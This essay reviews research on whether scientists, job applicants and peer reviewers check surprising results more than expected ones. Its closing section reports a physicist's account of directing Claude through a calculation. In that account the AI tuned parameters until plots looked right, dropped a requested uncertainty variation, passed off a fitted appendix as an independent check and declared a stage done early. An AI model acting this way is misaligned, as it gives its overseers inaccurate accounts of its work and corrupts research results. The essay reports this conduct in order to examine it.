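Part of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Fugelsang and colleagues classified scientists' explanation for each result, while Baker counted how often the scientists reasoned about it. Scientists could blame the method in one sentence and then spend twenty minutes on what the result would mean if it were true. Baker also chose one of the two presenters because an important discovery occurred at one of that presenter's meetings, so the sample is a poor guide to how often scientists build theories from surprises. In both studies, unexpected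 results got most of the attention.

Even among the 27 unexpected results, between four and ten took up most of the discussion. The scientists proposed new hypotheses for all six results that contradicted their current hypothesis and came from the main part of an experiment. They were less interested in surprises from control conditions, which are comparison runs that often serve to show whether the method is working. Only 4 of 11 surprising control results led to a new hypothesis, compared with 10 of 16 others. Numbers this small could easily differ by chance, but Baker warns that if a control gives a strange result because the method has failed, a scientist who ignores it may draw the wrong conclusion from the main result. This matters most when the main result looks right, because the control may then be the only sign that the method failed.

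In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton watched scientists outside meetings, as they examined their own data on a computer screen. They filmed two astronomers for 53 minutes studying the flow of gas in a ring-shaped galaxy, and a physicist for 15 minutes checking a computer model of a laser striking a pellet. They noted each new feature of the data that the scientists mentioned, classified it as expected or anomalous, and counted how often the scientists referred to it again before opening a new image.

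The astronomers returned to each anomaly 7.4 times on average and to each expected feature 1.7 times. The physicist's averages were 5.0 and 1.2. *That's Odd!*, an earlier report by Trickett, Trafton and colleagues on the same sessions, divided the recordings into episodes differently and got 7.6 and 1.5 for the astronomers, and 3.0 and 1.25 for the physicist. The size of the difference therefore depends somewhat on how the returns are counted, particularly for the physicist, who mentioned only nine features.

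In two cases, this extra attention to a surprise involved thinking about the limits of the data or display. When the physicist couldn't find an expected peak on a graph, he suspected that it was too small to see and changed the scale. When the astronomers saw no hydrogen in a part of the galaxy where they expected some, one wondered whether the observations had covered a wide enough range of velocities. But when one astronomer remarked that star formation was concentrated in the galaxy's ring, as expected, he pointed to the colours that showed it and moved on.

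The astronomers also used different evidence for anomalies than for expected features. They tested four of their five developed explanations for anomalies against the image, but used what they already knew about galaxies to argue for or against both of their explanations for expected features. Seven explanations are too few to show a general pattern, but they fit the idea that people go back to the data mainly when something looks wrong.

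However, some of the difference in the counts may come from how Trickett and colleagues classified the features. They sometimes classified a feature as anomalous because a scientist had questioned it, and a feature that somebody questions is likely to come up again.

Most of the extra attention these scientists gave to surprises was useful, which makes asymmetric scrutiny much harder to condemn. In the immunology laboratory, 14 of the 27 unexpected results led to new hypotheses, while none of the expected ones did. Trickett and colleagues cite a study of the biochemist Hans Krebs, which found that his habit of pursuing surprising results was crucial to his discovery of the urea cycle, the series of reactions by which the body gets rid of excess nitrogen. A laboratory that moved half of its attention from surprising results to expected ones might catch more mistakes but make fewer discoveries.

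These observations don't show how many mistakes the scientists missed, because the observers didn't know which expected results were wrong. Ferman and Finamor could count the misses in their coding test because they had planted the mistake themselves.

### The World Bank coding test

Ferman and Finamor ran the test in 2024 and 2025, when the World Bank was recruiting research assistants and fellows for its development economics department. Candidates took a data task in the first round of screening. Of the 1,171 who started it, 1,036 agreed to share their answers for research. About 94% had a master's degree or were studying for one, and 86% had taken a course in econometrics, the statistics that economists use.

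Ferman and Finamor first gave the candidates an expectation by showing them the results of six real trials of programmes that adapt teaching to each pupil's level. All six programmes had raised test scores, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread). The candidates then read about a fictional trial of a similar programme and guessed its effect. More than 87% chose a value between 0.08 and 0.16.

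Candidates next received data on pupils in two states, which the task described as very similar, and had to estimate the programme's effect in each. The dataset recorded missing test scores as 99, and the data dictionary, a file explaining each variable, defined this code. The task also gave the score range as −6 to 6, so anyone who checked the highest score in the data would have seen that something was wrong.

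A candidate who left the 99s in the data gave absent pupils impossibly high scores. The programme would then appear to work if slightly more scores were missing in schools that had it, and to do harm if slightly more were missing in the other schools. Because 99 is far outside the normal range, a difference of only about 0.15 percentage points in the share of missing scores produces an apparent effect of 0.15 standard deviations.

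Ferman and Finamor built the data so that the mistake gave a positive effect in one state and a negative effect in the other. The true effect was about zero in both. A random draw decided which one a candidate saw first:

| | Positive result first | Negative result first |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, with the 99s left in | +0.149 | −0.160 |
| Second estimate, with the 99s left in | −0.160 | +0.149 |
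| Either estimate, with the 99s removed | about 0 | about 0 |

The positive result matched the six earlier trials in direction and size, so it was expected. The negative result was about as large but in the opposite direction.

Since real jobs were at stake, the test also had to be fair. Candidates couldn't return to earlier questions until the end, when they could change any of their answers. The World Bank scored only the final answers, and by then every candidate had faced both states. A candidate who noticed the 99s only in the second state could still correct the first answer and lose nothing. Ferman and Finamor used candidates' first answers for their study.

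#### Two ways to measure the effect of surprise

The main analysis included only candidates who had run a regression correctly in an earlier question, because a candidate who can't run one will get the wrong answer whether or not they notice the 99s. This left 807 people, 788 of whom had the answers needed for the main estimates.

Ferman and Finamor imagine four kinds of candidate. A share *a* would always spot the error. A share *s* would spot it only if it gave an unexpected result, and a share *c* only if the results from the two states contradicted each other. The rest would never spot it. The experiment was meant to measure *s*.

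The simplest way is to compare the two groups on the first question:

- Negative result first: *a* + *s* spot the error.
- Positive result first: *a* spot the error.
- Difference: *s*.

In the group with the expected, positive result, 7.8% spotted the error, compared with 8.8% in the group with the unexpected, negative result.

The second estimate uses only the candidates who missed the error on the first question and noticed it on the second. By then, those who began with the positive result had reached the negative one, and the other group had reached the positive one:

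- Positive result first, now negative: *s* + *c* newly spot the error.
- Negative result first, now positive: *c* newly spot the error.
- Difference: *s*.

Only 0.5% of those who moved from a negative to a positive result newly spotted the error, compared with about 2% of those who moved from a positive to a negative one. This estimated difference of about 1.5 points is much more precise than the estimate from the first question, because so few people spotted the error at this stage that their number varies less by chance. However, it is based on only about two people in the first group and eight in the second, out of roughly 400 candidates in each.

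The calculation assumes that a contradiction is equally noticeable whichever result comes first, but a negative result may be more alarming after a positive one than the other way round. Ferman and Finamor reply, correctly, that this would still show that people's checking depends on their results. However, the candidates would then be reacting partly to a conflict between two of their own results, which a researcher with only one dataset would never see.

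Finally, Ferman and Finamor combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. The published figures imply that the second-question estimate received about nine-tenths of the weight. The combined difference is 1.4 percentage points, an 18% increase over the 7.8% who spotted the error when the result was expected. They describe this increase as "almost 20%".

### How strong the result is

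Before they had the results, Ferman and Finamor registered an analysis plan that named one main outcome, whether a candidate answered the first of the two questions correctly. They found no statistically significant effect on that outcome. They added the second-question estimate afterwards, when they noticed that it was more precise, and they say so in the paper.

The table gives the main estimates. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if surprise had no effect.

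| Estimate | Difference (percentage points) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question (preregistered) | 1.03 | 1.99 | 0.61 |
| Second question (added later) | 1.46 | 0.77 | 0.060 |
| Combined | 1.41 | 0.73 | 0.051 |
| Combined, including people who failed the regression question | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Combined, 2024 candidates only | 1.72 | 0.77 | 0.027 |
| Combined, 2025 candidates only | 0.93 | 1.35 | 0.47 |

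The plan specified a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. This halves the p-value for the first question to 0.30, still far from significant, and lowers the combined p-value to 0.028. When Ferman and Finamor adjusted for candidates' backgrounds and test scores, the combined estimate stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 points, with two-sided p-values between 0.04 and 0.08.

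There are good arguments for the added estimate, which uses the same random draw as the planned one and gives a similar answer. But an estimate chosen after the results are in deserves less trust than one chosen beforehand, even when the reasons for it are sound. We can't know whether Ferman and Finamor would have looked for a second estimate if the first had clearly confirmed their hypothesis. Physicists use blind analysis to guard against the same problem.

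The planned test also had little chance of succeeding. If surprise raises detection from 7.8% to 9.2%, then by a standard calculation a study would need about 12,000 candidates to have an 80% chance of finding the difference on the first question alone. The planned target was at least 800, so the test's failure is weak evidence against an effect. The combined estimate is fairly weak evidence for one. Taken at face value, its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 2.8 percentage points, so the relative increase could be almost nothing or more than a third.

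A pilot study provides weak evidence that the effect could be larger. Ferman and Finamor had tested a similar task on 247 candidates for research jobs at a different organisation, using fictional data on computer-aided learning in mathematics. When the result was expected, 8.0% spotted the error, almost the same share as at the World Bank. When it was unexpected, the share was 6.7 percentage points higher. With so few people, that difference could also have arisen by chance (p = 0.107), and its confidence interval easily includes the later estimate of 1.4 points.

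#### Most people missed the error either way

The 18% increase is relative to a low detection rate. By the combined estimate, about 92.2% of candidates missed the error when the result was expected and about 90.8% missed it when the result was unexpected. An error that gave the expected result was therefore only about 1.5% more likely to be missed than one that gave a surprising result, so a gap this size would do little by itself to skew published errors towards expected results.

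Nine in ten candidates found and reported that the programme did harm, even though they had just seen six trials in which programmes of this kind helped pupils. The molecular biologists blamed the method for 88% of their unexpected results, but suspecting a mistake is much easier than finding it, and Fugelsang and colleagues don't report how often the biologists found the fault they suspected.

Ferman and Finamor had no reliable record of how long candidates spent on the task, so they could not tell whether those who missed the error had looked for it. They measured whether candidates found the error and could only infer that a surprising result made them look harder.

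#### Better training did not remove the difference

Ferman and Finamor found no sign that skilled programmers were less affected by whether the result was expected. Among all the candidates, 9.6% of those who scored above the median on the two opening questions spotted the error when the result was expected, compared with 3.9% of the others. A surprising result raised the detection rate by 1.4 percentage points for the higher scorers and 0.6 points for the rest.

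When Ferman and Finamor divided candidates by their score on a separate coding test or by their knowledge of how to evaluate programmes, the better group again had the larger estimated effect, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was between candidates who had calculated their standard errors correctly in an earlier question and those who hadn't, and even that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.098).

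These comparisons don't show that training makes people more biased. When Ferman and Finamor looked only at candidates who could run a regression, the effect of surprise was almost the same for high and low scorers, at 1.4 and 1.3 points. High scorers already found the error far more often, so surprise made less relative difference to them. Skill helped people find the error and didn't clearly protect them from asymmetric scrutiny, but the evidence is too imprecise to say much more.

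### Job applicants and working scientists

The candidates resembled junior researchers, and many of them presumably became research assistants who write code for published studies. But the task differed from research in ways that could make the effect smaller or larger than in a laboratory.

The most important difference is that candidates had no reason to want the programme to work. They wanted the right answer because it might help them get a job. A researcher who has spent three years on a teaching programme has a strong reason to want a positive result. The experiment therefore measured the effect of expecting a result, with little influence from wanting it. Ferman and Finamor suggest that people may also check results less when they are favourable, but they did not test this. If they are right, the gap in checking could be larger among scientists who both expect and want the same answer.

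The result was also only fairly mildly surprising, because an educational programme can harm pupils and an effect of −0.16 is no larger in magnitude than the effects in the earlier trials. Candidates might have reacted more strongly to an effect of −5, as the researcher in the blood-pressure example did to a 40-point rise. The test is therefore more informative about modest errors than gross ones.

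The instructions may have discouraged checking too. They told candidates which regression to run and which variables to use, so some people probably thought their job was just to follow the steps and report the result. A scientist who chose the method would feel more responsible for the result. But people taking a coding test may suspect a trap, and these candidates had a data dictionary that explained the problem, whereas scientists often work with data whose oddities nobody has written down.

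The stakes are harder to compare. A wrong answer could hurt a candidate's chances, but the task was optional and some of the jobs didn't involve coding. A published error can damage a scientist's reputation, but only if somebody finds it. Scientists also have more opportunities to catch a mistake, since they may work with the same data for months and show the results to colleagues. The candidates' task was short, and they had to give an answer before they could move on.

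The task's instructions gave no time limit, but people applying for jobs may still have hurried. Poldrack's Stanford laboratory, where a data-conversion bug had inflated a measure in the expected direction, said its members had been pushing to share the work quickly because a large study already under way could use their advice. They thought their checking had probably been less systematic as a result. Time pressure could widen the gap in checking if people skip the checks on results that look right and keep the ones on results that look wrong. The World Bank experiment didn't test this, because it didn't vary the time available.

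The test also covered only one kind of error, a 99 among scores between −6 and 6. Anyone who checks the variable's range can see it, whether or not the final result is surprising. Other mistakes, such as a reversed sign or a wrongly merged file, may not show up in a simple summary of the data. A surprising result may then be the only clue, so the difference in how often people catch errors behind expected and unexpected results could be much larger.

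The latest version of the paper dates from September 2025. Ferman and Finamor also released it as a discussion paper through the Institute for Replication, a network that rechecks published research, but this was not a replication of their experiment. No independent team appears to have repeated the test. A good replication would use an error that more people can find. If about half of candidates caught it when the result was expected, a study of around 1,000 people would have a good chance of detecting the same 18% relative increase.

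## Peer reviewers and the errors that reached print

Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor usually asks two or three outside experts to look for problems. These peer reviewers didn't do the work, so they might catch mistakes that the authors missed because the result looked right. But they usually come from the authors' own field and often expect the same answers. They also tend to see only the manuscript, without the code.

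Researchers have tested reviewers by sending them manuscripts with identical methods and different results.

### Identical methods, different results

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*. The journal promoted behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for good work in class. Critics had recently argued that rewards spoil a child's natural interest in a task, and behaviourists strongly disagreed. The manuscript described a fictional experiment on this question, in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles.

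In one version, the rewards did not harm the children's interest, as a behaviourist would expect and hope. In another, Mahoney swapped two of the curves on the graph so that the rewards seemed to harm it. A third group of reviewers saw no results. Mahoney received 67 reviews and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6. For the final recommendation, 0 meant rejection and 6 meant acceptance without changes.

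| Average rating | Positive results | Negative results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The reviewers agreed that the topic mattered, but they rated the same methods much lower when the results contradicted behaviourism. Two more groups read ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted as either for or against behaviourism. These groups gave the lowest recommendations, 0.5 and 1.4, and the favourable discussion didn't help.

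The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney hadn't intended. The methods section described dividing eight children into three equal groups, which is impossible, and the results table showed data for 12 children. Of the reviewers who read a version with positive results, 25% pointed out the mistake, compared with 71.4% of those who read one with negative results.

That is a large difference, but the percentages come from 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14, and a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.047. Mahoney also hadn't planned the comparison. Among the reviewers who saw no results, 36% mentioned the problem, although they had only one of the two contradictions to notice. This is closer to the figure for positive results, so the difference may have come more from unwelcome results making reviewers look harder than from welcome results making them relax. With ambiguous results,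 reviewers mentioned the mistake more often when the discussion favoured behaviourism (54% against 29%), the opposite of what one would predict, though this could easily be chance.

Mahoney could count only the reviewers who mentioned the mistake. A reviewer who likes a paper may notice a small mistake and not report it, while one arguing for rejection has a reason to list every fault. The gap may therefore partly reflect what reviewers reported rather than what they noticed. But an error that a reviewer notices and doesn't mention is still likely to reach print.

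Emerson and colleagues (2010) planted errors and used far more reviewers. They wrote two versions of a fictional trial of antibiotics for people having joint replacements or spine surgery. All the patients received a dose before the operation, and half continued treatment for 24 hours afterwards. In one version, one treatment worked better, and in the other there was no clear difference. Science News' *Journal bias* describes the five mistakes in each manuscript as subtle enough to need careful reading. The team sent the manuscripts to 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals and received 210 reviews. The reviewers knew they might get a test paper at some point that year.

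| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The preference for publishing the positive version came mainly from *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where 98% of reviewers recommended publishing it, compared with 71% for the other version. At the second journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

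This is the best evidence that reviewers, like authors, check results unequally, but it concerns positive results, which aren't necessarily expected. Surgeons were still arguing about which treatment was better, and the team had chosen the question partly because either answer would affect patients' care. Reviewers may also have looked for flaws in the no-difference version because a badly run trial can miss a real effect.

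On average, reviewers missed about 92% of the planted errors in the positive version of the paper and 83% in the other, so they were about 1.1 times as likely to miss an error if the result was positive. This gap is larger than the one Ferman and Finamor found among job applicants, but the main problem in both experiments was that people missed most errors whatever the result.

Reviewers can also favour a paper and still find as many errors in it. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports a test in which 119 reviewers at an orthopaedic journal read a manuscript with five subtle errors. Of those who could see the prestigious authors' names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who couldn't. Both groups found about the same number of errors. Trust in the authors seems to have affected reviewers' verdicts more than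 their checking, so a high acceptance rate for expected results wouldn't by itself show that reviewers had checked them less.

### What reviewers believed beforehand

Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for. The psychologist Jonathan Koehler (1993) instead compared two groups with opposite beliefs, parapsychologists and sceptics of the paranormal. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, a blog post by Ersby (2013), summarises the experiment. Koehler sent descriptions of a fictional telepathy study to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. Roughly 74 parapsychologists (38%) and 39 sceptics (30%) replied. The study either supported telepathy or didn't, and it was either well or badly run. The badly run version had weaknesses, for example, in how it randomised the trials and separated the "sender" from the "receiver".

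Both groups gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with them. The sceptics did so slightly more, though the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Koehler had found the same preference among graduate students in science. He concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly if they agree with its findings, and to doubt it if they don't.

The written comments fit this explanation less well. Most were negative, and well-run studies didn't receive significantly fewer negative comments than badly run ones. The experiment shows that beliefs changed the ratings, but it offers little evidence that people found more real flaws in the studies they disliked.

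Later research suggests that expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023) found that beliefs influenced psychological scientists' judgements of hypothetical studies more than they influenced undergraduates'. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading it. Those who predicted correctly rated its methods more highly.

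Showing reviewers the data might not be enough either. Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, showed 171 computer science students a graph of wealth and happiness. In the graph, richer people were less happy overall, but happier than poorer people of the same age. Among the students who had expected a positive relationship, 35% said the data suggested that wealth leads to happiness, compared with 13% of those who had expected a negative one.

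Koehler's two groups leaned in opposite directions, so an editor could balance the checking by picking one reviewer from each. But many fields have no opposing group. Adding reviewers with the same expectations makes it more likely that someone finds a mistake, but expected results probably keep their advantage. Individual reviewers do vary. Mahoney's reviewers predicted that their agreement on the quality of the methods would be 0.69, where 1 is perfect, but it was 0.03.

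The closest thing to a recent replication found a smaller bias. For *Metascience on Peer Review*, Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz added a fake abstract to the real submissions to a 2015 psychology conference. According to Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, the 127 reviewers scored it about one point higher out of ten when its result was statistically significant (p = 0.039). The organisers thought this difference was too small to have much affected which submissions they accepted. However, the abstract was at most 300 words long, and the organisers were unusually concerned about publication bias. The experiment also measured reviewers' recommendations rather than the errors they found, so it doesn't show whether the gap in Emerson and colleagues' experiment would appear again.

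### Which way published mistakes point

If authors and reviewers both check expected results less, more of the published mistakes should favour what the authors expected. Rosenthal found that about two-thirds of observers' recording errors favoured their own hypothesis. This is suggestive, but the observers made those errors while collecting data, so the finding can't show whether anyone checked the results selectively afterwards. It also can't show whether some observers deliberately recorded what they wanted.

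Psychology papers allow a better test because they usually print a p-value next to the numbers that produced it, so anyone can redo the calculation. Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts checked 281 articles for *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals* (2011). They found that about 18% of the statistical results were reported incorrectly and about 15% of the articles had at least one error that changed whether a result counted as significant. Nuzzo reports that more than 90% of such errors in a 2011 analysis made a nonsignificant result significant, in line with the researchers' expectations.

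That figure sounds damning, but psychologists report far more significant results than nonsignificant ones, so we have to take the totals into account. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program called statcheck to recalculate 258,105 results from eight journals. About 13% of the articles with readable results had an error that changed a conclusion. The published counts imply roughly 3,080 results that authors wrongly called significant and 510 that they wrongly called nonsignificant. The size of the imbalance depends on what one divides these numbers by:

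| Comparison | Wrongly called significant | Wrongly called nonsignificant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors that changed a conclusion | 86% | 14% |
| Share of the results that authors called significant or nonsignificant | 1.56% | 0.97% |
| Share of the results that deserved the opposite label | 5.6% | 0.3% |

The 1.56% is the relevant figure for judging how far to trust a significant result, and it is only moderately higher than the figure for nonsignificant results. Comparing 5.6% with 0.3% is a better way to check whether mistakes favour significance, because those figures are based on the recalculated statistics. But this comparison exaggerates the bias, because a p-value of 0.06 needs only a small error to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, while a p-value of 0.0001 needs a large one to rise above it.

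Nuijten and colleagues give three possible explanations for the imbalance. Researchers may deliberately round p-values down, as about 20% of psychologists admitted doing in a survey. They may fail to double-check significant results because they expected them. Or they may make mistakes equally in both directions, but journals more often publish the mistakes that make a result significant. The program can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't identify which results the researchers expected, since researchers sometimes predict that there will be no difference.

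Gelman (2011), in *more bad news the misreporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, notes that Bakker and Wicherts requested raw data to find out where the errors came from, but only 24% of the authors shared it. *The Search for Significance* found mistakes in about 21% of 5,218 psychology papers. It also found signs that authors chose thresholds and tests to their advantage, though its author allows that they may have done so without realising it.

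Misprinted p-values are the easiest errors to find. In *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (2026), Abel Brodeur and 375 co-authors re-examined the data and code behind 110 articles from leading journals. They could computationally reproduce more than 85% of the articles, but about a quarter contained non-trivial coding errors. A reproducible result can still be wrong, because rerunning a faulty script gives the same wrong answer.

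The team also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and 72% of the significant results stayed significant and in the same direction. The rest may have depended on a mistake, or on a specification that happened to give a significant result or was chosen because it did. The project is strong evidence that coding errors get through peer review at good journals. But the share of papers with errors doesn't show which way the errors pushed the results, so it can't show that authors checked selectively.

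Among the studies of authors, Ferman and Finamor's coding test comes closest to separating selective checking from deliberate choice, because the applicants had no reason to prefer a wrong answer. In the reviewer experiments, the experimenters wrote the papers, which rules out manipulation by authors, but a reviewer might still have noticed a flaw and chosen not to mention it.

### Three errors that reached print

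Gelman's sign error shows how hard it is for a reviewer to catch a mistake in a plausible paper. The paper appeared in 2008 in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, whose reviewers presumably knew a great deal about statistical mistakes. But a reversed variable in the data is hard to spot from a manuscript if the results make political sense. The undergraduate who found the error was replicating the work, which meant redoing the analysis however reasonable the results looked.

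The best-known spreadsheet error in economics appeared in a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who reported that the economies of rich countries with public debts above 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians cited the paper in support of spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, couldn't reproduce the figures, so he asked for the spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five of the 20 countries. In 2013 he and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published a corrected figure, average growth of 2.2% a year.

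The formula error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of it came from years missing from the data and from the way Reinhart and Rogoff had averaged the countries, which gave one terrible year in New Zealand as much weight as 19 years in Britain. They admitted the formula error but defended the averaging. The case combines a mistake with a disputable choice, and we can't know whether they would have checked the spreadsheet more carefully if heavily indebted countries had seemed to thrive. The case is also weak evidence about reviewers, because the paper appeared in a collection of conference papers that didn't go through ordinary peer review.

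An error by the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang produced a result that should have worried people. In 2001 Chang and a colleague at the Scripps Research Institute in California published a detailed structure of MsbA, a protein that moves fatty molecules across the membranes of bacteria. Biologists badly wanted one, partly because related proteins pump drugs out of cancer cells. But a program written in Chang's laboratory had swapped two columns of data, which reversed the structure's handedness, as in a mirror. The laboratory used the program for several later structures.

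Biochemists had evidence that didn't fit Chang's structures, but *Science* and other leading journals published them anyway. In 2006 researchers in Switzerland published the structure of a related protein, which looked very different from his. Chang then traced the problem to the program and retracted five papers, three of them from *Science*.

A result that clashes with other evidence should get more checking, and perhaps Chang's did, but nobody found the swapped columns for five years. Once the structures were in print, reviewers came to expect results that agreed with them, and correct evidence against them looked suspicious. The biochemist David Clarke later said that his team had struggled to persuade journals to accept results that contradicted Chang's.

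### When journals want a surprise

Chang's papers appealed to journals because they were new and important. Researchers may be more likely to catch an error that produces a surprising result, but if they miss it and editors prefer surprising results, the error may be easier to publish. *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* argues that selective editors and rewards for novelty push researchers towards new and usually significant findings.

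The experiments give limited support to the idea that reviewers prefer novelty. Emerson and colleagues compared a positive result with a finding of no difference, and neither was especially novel, although the *Science News* headline included the words "Novelty preferred". Elson, Huff and Utz did vary whether their fake abstract described an original study or a replication, and the reviewers showed no preference. Mahoney's reviewers were hostile to results that surprised them. In a grant competition at a medical research university, 142 experts assessed 150 proposals and rated them 4.5 percentile points lower for each standard deviation increase in novelty.

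Records of real submissions also leave it unclear how much editors favour positive results. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed manuscripts reporting controlled trials and found that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, after adjusting for the studies' quality and other characteristics. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so editors may have had no preference or quite a strong one. A positive result can also be predictable, so this comparison doesn't measure whether editors prefer surprising results.

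In Ferman and Finamor's test, an error was only about 1.5% more likely to survive if it gave the expected result. Journals could cancel that difference by favouring surprising results by the same small margin. If the gap in checking is much wider among working scientists, the preference would have to be stronger.

The two forces don't always work against each other, because authors and reviewers may expect different things. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) points out that when reviewers judge finished work, researchers can use their own beliefs to find results that will surprise everyone else. Suppose a biologist is almost sure that an unpopular theory is right, and a coding error seems to confirm it. The biologist has no reason to look for a mistake, and a journal's editors may be eager to publish such an unexpected result. Reviewers who doubt the theory might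 suspect an error, but they probably won't see one that is in the code.

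## A physicist supervising Claude through a calculation

Gelman's reversed sign and Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet formula were accidents that gave plausible results. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a different kind of mistake, in which an AI kept changing its work until the results looked right. Matthew Schwartz, a particle physicist at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 directing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation for a research paper. Anthropic published his essay about the work on its website the following March.

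The calculation concerned collisions between electrons and positrons, which can produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. The C-parameter is a number from 0 to 1 that describes the shape of the debris. It is 0 if the particles all fly out along a single line and 1 if they spread evenly in all directions. If only three particles come out, the C-parameter can't exceed 3/4, which it reaches when they have equal energies and fly off at 120 degrees to one another. A higher value requires at least four particles.

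Physicists predict how often each value of C occurs by a series of approximations. The first allows only three particles, so its prediction drops abruptly to zero at 3/4. The second adds a fourth particle and gives a spike that grows without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above. The real distribution should be smooth, and physicists can correct the prediction by summing the most troublesome terms from all the later approximations. Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber did this less precisely in 1997, so Schwartz knew roughly what the curve should look like.

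He allowed himself only text instructions. He didn't edit any files or paste in his own calculations, though he could paste in work by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0. The three models drew up a plan of 102 tasks, and Claude then wrote more than 110 drafts.

### Mistakes that showed and mistakes that didn't

The first mistakes were easy to see. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after doing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. When it compared its formulas with a computer simulation of the collisions, it struggled with factors of two and with how to group the data. After a few attempts, the formulas and the simulation agreed.

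By 22 December the draft looked professional, and its plots matched Schwartz's expectations. When he read it, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of finding out why they didn't. When he questioned a term containing the logarithm of 3, Claude replied, "You're right, I was just masking the problem."

After another couple of days of corrections, Claude could find nothing else wrong and made a plot with an uncertainty band that looked just as Schwartz would have hoped. Physicists draw such a band by varying certain energy scales in the calculation and seeing how far the prediction moves. Schwartz had asked for three kinds of variation, called hard, jet and soft. Claude decided the hard variation was too large and dropped it, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

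A careful reader could have found the missing variation. *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation* (Schwartz, 2025), a faulty draft of more than 70 pages that Schwartz has since put online, reports that changing the hard scale by a factor of two moved the prediction by about 70%. It calls this "unphysically large" and gives a technical reason for leaving it out. The final paper does vary the hard scale, and its whole uncertainty band is only about 15–20% either way, so the 70% was probably a symptom of a mistake in the draft's formula. Somebody should have rechecked the algebra, but Claude left the variation out of the plot.

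The draft's tables were less convincing than its plots. One listed "expected" values for the corrected curve, with a note that they were illustrative. Another gave a predicted value of about 80 at C = 0.76, although the draft's graph of the same quantity went up only to 0.5 in that region.

### The wrong formula at the centre

The most serious error was in the formula that the rest of the paper depended on. This formula splits the calculation into separate parts for the initial collision, each of the three jets, and the low-energy particles (soft radiation) that fly out between the jets.

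Claude had copied the jet parts from an earlier paper, co-written by Schwartz, on two other measures of a collision's shape. Anthropic's *Detailed Review of the Thrust/HJM Shoulder Paper* contains the notes Claude made on that paper for the project's first task. For those measures, a jet's effect depends on its total mass. But near C = 3/4, the direction a jet spreads in matters too. The three jets lie in a plane, and only particles that stray out of that plane can push C above 3/4. In the draft, a jet that spread within the plane had the same effect as one that spread out of it.

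The wrong formula was also fairly close to the right one, making a jet's effect on C only about 19% too large when averaged over all directions. Schwartz says the formula looked natural and even he didn't spot the mistake right away. He needed hours to confirm that the jet parts were the problem. Once he told Claude to derive them from first principles, it corrected the formula and recalculated the results that depended on it.

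Schwartz's faulty draft also reported two checks that seemed to support the formula. The first compared the formula with the simulation, testing two coefficients that describe how the spike rises near 3/4. Those coefficients are the same in the faulty draft and the final paper because the extra terms in the corrected jet and soft parts cancel. The comparison therefore could not detect the error, even if the agreement was genuine. Catani and Webber had also published both coefficients, so Claude knew what values it was supposed to get.

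The second check was an appendix presented as an independent calculation of the soft radiation, with a result that exactly matched the value the formula required. The calculation depends on an integral over the directions in which a particle can fly out, so the answer should depend only on the angles between the jets. But the draft's answer also depended on the number of quark types, a dependence the integral could not have produced. The value most likely came from the formula itself rather than from an independent calculation. In the final paper, the corresponding integral gives the logarithm of 3, which comes from the 120-degree angles.

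Claude more or less admitted to doing this elsewhere. When Schwartz challenged a document that was supposed to verify the formulas, Claude pointed out that the document described the coefficients in an appendix as "constructed to satisfy" the consistency condition, and conceded that this was not a verification.

### Why this is worse than a random bug

When a plot looked wrong, Claude changed the plot or the parameters until the result looked right. An ordinary bug gives the expected answer only by luck, so it normally produces a surprise that makes people look for a mistake. Claude's changes removed that surprise. They also made the plot's appearance almost worthless as evidence, because Claude could make a good-looking plot whether or not the calculation was correct.

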